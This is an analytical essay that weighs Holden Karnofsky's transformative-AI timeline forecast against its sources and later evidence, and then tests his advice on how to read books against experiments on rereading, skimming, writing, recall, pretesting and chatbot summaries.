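Ajeya Cotra developed the biological anchors method at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. In the semi-informative priors report, Tom Davidson ignored most of what is known about AI and considered only how long people had been trying to build such a system, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. In the survey, a minority of the researchers answered a slightly different question and gave much later dates.

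Karnofsky doesn't say how he combined these figures. If he weighted the survey and the biological anchors equally, his probability for 2100 implies a weight of about 15% for Davidson's report, and his probability for 2060 implies almost none. One reason may be that he treats the report mainly as evidence about the burden of proof. He uses it to argue that transformative AI this century shouldn't be too surprising, and takes his probabilities from elsewhere.

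In 2022, two readers tried to find faults in the forecast as part of an organised exercise. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, checked his summaries of the three sources against the originals and found that they essentially agreed. They then fitted probability curves to the sources' figures for 2036 and 2100 and combined them in several ways. The individual and combined curves gave these ranges:

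- **By 2036:** 8–25%
- **By 2060:** 11–42%
- **By 2100:** 18–80%

Karnofsky's 50% estimate for 2060 is above the range for that year. Simon and Vasco still found it reasonable, because the curves are less accurate between the two dates used to fit them and because two of the sources give about 50%. They also found his forecast as a whole reasonable, but asked him to define transformative AI more clearly and explain how much weight he had given each source. They noted that six of the nine pieces in his summary table were Open Philanthropy analyses, as he had disclosed.

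Their exercise shows that the forecast follows fairly well from its sources. It is weaker evidence that the sources are right, because they looked at the outside reviewers' credentials but did not analyse the reviews. The biological anchors report is also extremely uncertain. Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, but she thought anything from about 2% to 45% could be defensible.

### The worry about insularity

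Karnofsky agrees that discussion of these questions was too small, homogeneous and insular. He understands why someone might see it as a story that smart people tell themselves about their place in history, with charts and numbers to support it. But he disagrees with ignoring the hypothesis until hundreds or thousands of experts have formed a field and reached a consensus.

He gives three reasons. Transformative AI might arrive before such a field exists. Publicising the hypothesis is the best way to attract people who can refute it. Anyone who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem. He thinks some risk of self-delusion is acceptable "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most".

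The first and third reasons are persuasive arguments for acting under uncertainty, but they don't make the estimate of 50% by 2060 any more accurate. Karnofsky partly recognises a weakness in the second reason: the best critics may find the whole subject too silly to address. In 2012 he took experts' silence to mean that they had good counterarguments, and by 2021 he was encouraged that nobody had produced one, but silence is poor evidence for either conclusion.

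Friendships and jobs can also narrow a person's social circle. When Karnofsky wrote his 2016 account, he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Karnofsky wrote in the Open Philanthropy document that his changing social circle had affected his views, but only to a relatively minor degree. He and Carlsmith have since joined Anthropic.

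### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

Karnofsky works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he rates humanity's handling of AI as "pretty close to a 0" out of ten, but he gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if people remain this reckless.

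Many forecasters now expect very capable AI much sooner than 2060. The change began soon after Karnofsky published his forecast. At that time, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was 2055. Simon and Vasco found that it had moved to 2040 by the end of May 2022.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's sceptical November 2025 analysis, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic appears to be the only AI company with an official date.

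Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the evidence in July 2026. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. That length had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. The best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and they had reached the limit of what METR could measure. Wiblin was impressed but cautioned that these tasks are neatly specified and come from the field where AI is strongest, and that AI research involves much more than writing software.

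None of these figures measures exactly what Karnofsky forecast. A system could match Nobel Prize winners and still take years to change the economy, and a model that writes software for a day without help might not be able to run a research programme. His own definition is the vaguest, because he doesn't say how different the future must be to count as qualitatively different.

It is also too early to score his probabilities. The first date in the forecast is 2036, for which he said only "more than 10%", and that is compatible with almost any outcome. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and a critic says he should have given a much higher figure, he can reply that he set no upper limit.

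Even a very accurate forecast would be little evidence about how to read, because a reader who spent a few minutes copying the figures from the survey of AI researchers would have ended up close to Karnofsky's forecast. The years of reports and reviews gave him reasons for his numbers and a much better idea of where they might be wrong, but a score for accuracy wouldn't measure either.

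## Do experiments and readers' experience bear the post out?

Psychologists have tested several of the activities in Karnofsky's table, and their results are much more direct evidence about how to read than the accuracy of anyone's forecasts. They usually compare two ways of studying a text and report the difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect size of 0.5 means the average person in the higher-scoring group outscored about 69% of the other group.

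### One reading, slow or fast

Karnofsky's low opinion of simple reading has some support. Rivers, Berdelis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Covert Prequestioning Enhance Learning?*, had 165 undergraduates read about Saturn and Yellowstone, then play Tetris for five minutes before a multiple-choice test. The students got 42% of the questions right on a passage they had simply read. Each question had four options, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 23% of the answers. But the questions were about details, such as which of Yellowstone's geysers is the tallest, so a student could miss most of them and still have grasped the main points.

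The table puts skimming only three points below a slow reading. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, gave 32 students about five minutes with each of two magazine articles, too little to read even half of one at normal speed. The students could skim all of one article, but were given only the first or second half of the other, which they read straight through. They then judged 54 statements about each article as true or false. Skimming helped them judge important statements, but not minor details or inferences. It also made them more likely to call any statement true, including false ones.

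The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, which compared skimming with reading the first or second half of every paragraph. Eye-tracking showed that skimmers spent longer on the beginnings of paragraphs and the tops of pages.

Skimming is reasonable when time is short, but that doesn't make it almost as good as reading everything. In the older experiments Duggan and Payne review, people who read faster remembered less, and their memory for important points suffered about as much as their memory for details. This counts against Karnofsky's claim that the gap between skimming and full reading is small, at least soon after reading. Slow readers might lose most of their advantage within a year, but only a much later test could show that.

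### Reading it again

Rereading a text straight after the first reading helps very little. In *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts*, Callender and McDaniel (2009) ran four experiments with textbook chapters and a *Scientific American* article. With few exceptions, people who read the text twice did no better on multiple-choice questions, short answers or summaries than people who read it once. Good readers gained no more than poor ones. In *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video* (2024), MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod describe two explanations from earlier research, which are that people may skim the second time and that their minds wander more.

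Waiting between readings works better than rereading immediately. In 2005, Rawson and Kintsch had undergraduates read a text on carbon sequestration once, twice in a row, or twice with a week between. On an immediate test, the students who had waited a week did no better than those who had read it once. On a test two days later, they did better than both other groups. Greving and Richter (2021), in *Beyond the Distributed Practice Effect*, give the effect sizes as 0.73 for recall and 0.53 for comprehension.

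But Karnofsky's gap is three years, and a gap can be too long. Verkoeijen, Rikers and Ozsoy (2008), in *Distributed rereading can hurt the spacing effect in text memory*, tested students two days after their second reading of a long text. Those who had waited four days between readings remembered more than those who had reread it at once, but those who had waited three and a half weeks did not. One explanation is that a second reading helps partly by bringing the first to mind, which is harder once the reader has forgotten most of it. After three years, rereading might be almost like reading for the first time.

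This doesn't refute the row in the table. Longer gaps seem to suit people who need to remember something for longer, and Karnofsky wants to know a book for years. He also expects later readings to teach more because the reader already knows where the argument is going, which none of these experiments tested.

### Reading about it instead

Apart from the title, which takes only seconds to read, reviews give readers by far the most for their time in Karnofsky's table, but apparently nobody has given one group a book and another its reviews and then tested both. In the closest experiment, *Comparing the effectiveness of multiple text reading and rereading on knowledge retention* (Seban, Urban and Sikl, 2025), 186 psychology students either read several texts, reread one text, or read one text once. A day later, those who had read several texts and those who had reread one did slightly better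 than those who had read one text once. After a week, the students who had read several texts were ahead of the rereaders too, and had forgotten little since the first day.

Rereaders also grew more confident with each reading and overestimated what they knew, while students who read several texts underestimated it. This suggests that reading several accounts of a subject is better than rereading one. It is weaker evidence for reading reviews, which usually cover only part of a book and assume some knowledge of its field.

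### Writing and recalling

Writing about a subject helps people learn it, though not dramatically. In *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics*, Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020) combined 56 experiments in which schoolchildren wrote about what they were studying. The average effect size was 0.30, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

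Karnofsky recommends writing in which the reader weighs counterarguments and reaches a verdict. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) reports an effect of 0.42 for argumentative writing in seven studies and 0.34 for informational writing in 18. The margins of error overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. These results don't suggest that writing could more than triple what a person gets from a book, as Karnofsky's table implies. But the writer in the table also spends three to six times as long on the book as the slow reader, so Karnofsky isn't attributing the whole difference to writing.

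A harder result for the post comes from Karpicke and Blunt (2011), in *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping*. Eighty undergraduates studied a short text about sea otters in one of four ways:

- They read it once.
- They read it in four consecutive sessions.
- They read it and then, with the text in front of them, drew a diagram of its ideas and how they were connected.
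- They read it, wrote down all they could remember, read it again and wrote down all they could remember again.

The last two methods took equal time. A week later, the students who had recalled the text scored 67%, and those who had drawn diagrams scored 45%. Drawing diagrams worked no better than more reading, though all three longer methods beat a single reading.

In a second experiment, 120 students tried both diagrams and recall, and 101 of them did better after recall. Recall led to better results even when the final test was to draw a diagram from memory. Yet 90 of the 120 had expected diagrams to work at least as well. Karpicke and Blunt concluded that calling a task "active" doesn't show how much people will learn from it.

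Much of Karnofsky's active engagement resembles the diagrams, because the reader does it with the book open. In *Honesty about reading*, he describes rereading a book while trying to summarise it. He never suggests closing the book and testing oneself, although this method has the best experimental support. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies in which self-testing beat restudying, with an effect size of 0.50, and another in which self-testing helped people apply what they had learned to new questions, with an effect size of 0.40.

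The remedy takes very little extra work. A reader could write the first draft of each summary from memory and then open the book to correct it. Even silent recall seems to help. Rivers and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies in which silent recall beat methods such as rereading by 0.23, and answering aloud or in writing added another 0.17.

However, recall can't replace the rest of Karnofsky's method. A student who remembered every word of the passage about sea otters would also remember any mistakes in it. Karnofsky checks sources to find out whether a book is right, and none of these experiments measured how well people could judge whether what they read was right.

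### Questions before reading

In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky recommends committing to an answer before doing most of the reading. In the closest experiments, people guess the answers to questions about a text they haven't seen. *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) combined nearly a hundred comparisons and found an effect of 0.54 on the questions people had guessed at, but only 0.04 on everything else in the text.

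The students who read about Saturn and Yellowstone show the same pattern. They scored 54% on questions they had tried beforehand and 44% on related ones, hardly more than the 42% after reading alone. Those who typed their guesses got only 4% right, so guessing wrong did no obvious harm. Guessing probably helped by directing their attention to the answers as they read.

This favours Karnofsky's procedure, since he wants a hypothesis to direct his reading and is happy to skip the rest. But guessing may help less with the kind of question he asks. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found that guessing did little for people's grasp of concepts, and that people were more likely to repeat a wrong guess about a concept than about a fact. Whether life has improved over history is a much more conceptual question than how high a geyser is. Telling people the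 right answers raised their scores when the same questions came up again, but Hausman and Rhodes think they had probably just memorised the answers. Karnofsky's reader has no answer key, so a great deal depends on whether he really argues the other side.

### From a passage to a book

These experiments used far shorter texts than the book Karnofsky imagines, which would have about 175,000 words at 350 words a page.

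| Experiment | Words in each text | Time before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Karpicke and Blunt, first experiment | 276 | one week |
| Rivers and colleagues | about 1,100 | five minutes |
| Rawson and Kintsch | 1,730 | none, or two days |
| Duggan and Payne | 3,134 and 3,252 | none |

The longest text in the table is less than 2% of the length of the book. A good author also returns to a book's main claims many times, which might make them easier to remember than anything in a passage about sea otters. Most people in the experiments were students who knew they would be tested. Someone reading history in the evenings usually has no test to prepare for and may pay less attention.

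The experiments can therefore help rank ways of studying, but they can't show that a slow reader retains 15% of a book or that anyone reaches 50%. They support writing about the text and leaving time between readings. They give much less support for gains as large as those Karnofsky claims from working on a book with the text open.

### Changing the book instead of the reader

Andy Matuschak's *Why books donʼt work* (2019) started from almost the same observation two years before Karnofsky's post. When Matuschak discusses a serious book, he can sketch its main claims, but he has nothing to say once somebody asks a basic question. Sometimes he has forgotten the details, but just as often he finds that he never understood the idea. He looked for formal studies of how much people absorb from such books and found none, so he too relies on readers recognising the experience.

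Matuschak blames the form of books. Readers learn by asking themselves questions, noticing what confuses them and deciding what to reread, he argues, but books are laid out as if people learned just by taking in sentences. Readers have to manage all this themselves while they are busy with unfamiliar ideas. Matuschak adds that inventing one's own exercises and judging one's own answers seems to help only people who already know both the subject and how to study it, and can get in the way for others.

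That is a serious problem for Karnofsky, whose advice is for people reading outside their field. It affects his two main methods differently. A reader who studies a dispute can take the questions from the reviewers, but one who writes a verdict on every key point must first decide which points are key and then find the best objection to each, with no teacher to judge the result.

Matuschak's own answer is to build the work into the text. With Michael Nielsen, he wrote *Quantum Country*, an introduction to quantum computing in which readers answer questions every few minutes about what they have just read. They answer the same questions again over the following days, weeks and months. Matuschak and Nielsen call this a "mnemonic medium" and hope it will make remembering almost effortless. It supplies the self-testing that Karnofsky's table lacks, though Matuschak admits that memory is only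 a small part of understanding. It also helps only with texts written this way, and most of the books Karnofsky has in mind are not.

### Readers who took the advice

In January 2022, the Passing Time blogger found 10–15% about right for his own reading of *The Selfish Gene*, but he had just seen Karnofsky's figures, which may have influenced his guess. His account of what writing did for him is better evidence, because it dates from months before the post. In February 2021, he was due to discuss Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" with friends. He caught himself planning a rebuttal before he had read the essay, and decided to read it with an open mind instead. He then wrote almost 2,000 words of summary and analysis, and changed his mind, concluding that reparations deserved serious consideration and that Congress should study them.

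This is one essay, short enough to write about in an evening or two. It also doesn't fit well with Karnofsky's later advice, because the blogger thought forming an opinion early would have stopped him from reading fairly.

Mo Putera accepted the table in 2021 but regretted it about four years later, calling the post "somewhat of a bad influence". Whenever Putera hesitated over a long nonfiction book, the second table came to mind as a reason not to read it. Putera eventually lost patience with the very long books that had once been a pleasure, and probably came to know more independent thinkers' worldviews shallowly and fewer in depth. Putera had done more of the laborious writing in the table's last row, but about topics and decisions instead of books, and didn't credit the post for it.

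Karnofsky warned that people who agreed with him would read far fewer books, but he expected them to feel embarrassed about it, not worse off. He limited the post to casual reading by non-experts, but that doesn't answer Putera, who seems to be just that sort of reader. Because giving up a book takes no effort while writing a verdict on one takes fifty hours, a reader can easily follow the advice to read less and never get round to the writing.

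### Hours inside another mind

Putera's regret makes most sense if a long book gives its reader something other than information. Sasha Chapin argues that it does in *Books are subjectivity-merging devices, not efficient information transfer devices*. Chapin was answering Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had said that almost no book is worth reading and that most should have been short blog posts. Chapin agrees that books are an inefficient way to pass on facts, but thinks they immerse people in the author's way of seeing until a handful of impressions sink in that would have meant little on their own.

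Chapin's example is Allen Carr's *Easy Way to Stop Smoking*, which helped Chapin quit. Its two main ideas are that a cigarette only relieves the discomfort the last one caused, and that cravings can't be very dangerous, because smokers sleep through them. A smoker can learn both in ten seconds and go on smoking. Chapin thinks they worked because of the book's tone, the confidence it gave, and its instruction to smoke while reading.

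The post's limited scope answers this fairly well. Karnofsky is discussing how to inform oneself, and someone reading a book to give up smoking doesn't much care what percentage of it they retain. But many people read history or philosophy partly to see the world as another person does, and they may not separate this from informing themselves. For them, the table leaves out part of what they get from the sixteen hours. A commenter on the Passing Time post similarly suggested that books he can't remember may still shape how he behaves, though he said he knew of no evidence either way.

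Chapin's argument also gives a reason to side with Karnofsky. Chapin compares reading to hypnosis and says that a skilled writer gradually gets readers to lower their guard. That is welcome in a book about smoking, but readers can also become absorbed in an argument that is wrong, so when a book presents a disputed theory of history, there is good reason to read its critics too.

### Asking a chatbot

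A reader in 2026 can get a book's gist and the main objections to it from an AI system without looking for reviews. *The case against vibe-reading* (2026) quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who recommends reading fewer books and "vibe-reading" more, which means giving a chatbot the text and asking about particular passages, arguments or themes. He makes exceptions for books with an outstanding style and a few dense enough to deserve reading page by page.

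The essay's main objection is that two people who have each read a book can correct one another, but if both have asked the same chatbot, the second adds nothing to the first. The essayist imagines hearing from an AI and from a neighbour that the stock market will rise, without realising that the neighbour got the idea from the same AI. If enough people get their views this way, they will mistake one opinion for a consensus. One reader replied that relying on a chatbot instead of an author just replaces one source with another. That is true for a single reader and a single book, but a thousand people using one chatbot may all share one source, whereas they would have many if they read different books.

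Three reviewers who disagree show a reader where the dispute is. A chatbot used in place of reviews, working from the text alone, may give only the author's side. If it does list objections, the reader still has to find out whether a real critic made them and whether they are fair. Karnofsky distrusts quotations until he has checked them, and AI summaries need the same checking.

The essayist also objects that some works lose their point when summarized. In the essayist's view, a student who can list the themes of Flannery O'Connor's stories without having read one has missed what the stories are for, and the same is true of great philosophy. The reader who replied about sources disagreed about philosophy, arguing that its ideas matter more than the author's words. The essayist accepts vibe-reading for manuals, almanacs and other books of separable facts. Most of the books Karnofsky has in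 mind fall between an almanac and a short story.

The same reader doesn't vibe-read, but wondered whether to start if it means asking questions and arguing with a text instead of reading passively. Whether it means that depends on how much of the work the reader leaves to the chatbot. Someone who asks for the five main points is reading a summary, but someone who writes down the argument from memory, asks the chatbot what is missing and checks its answer against the book is practising recall and getting some of the feedback that Matuschak says books don't provide.

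Chatbots can also help before the reading starts. The blog Learning and the Brain describes a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which students learned more when they tried to answer questions written by ChatGPT before reading the text.
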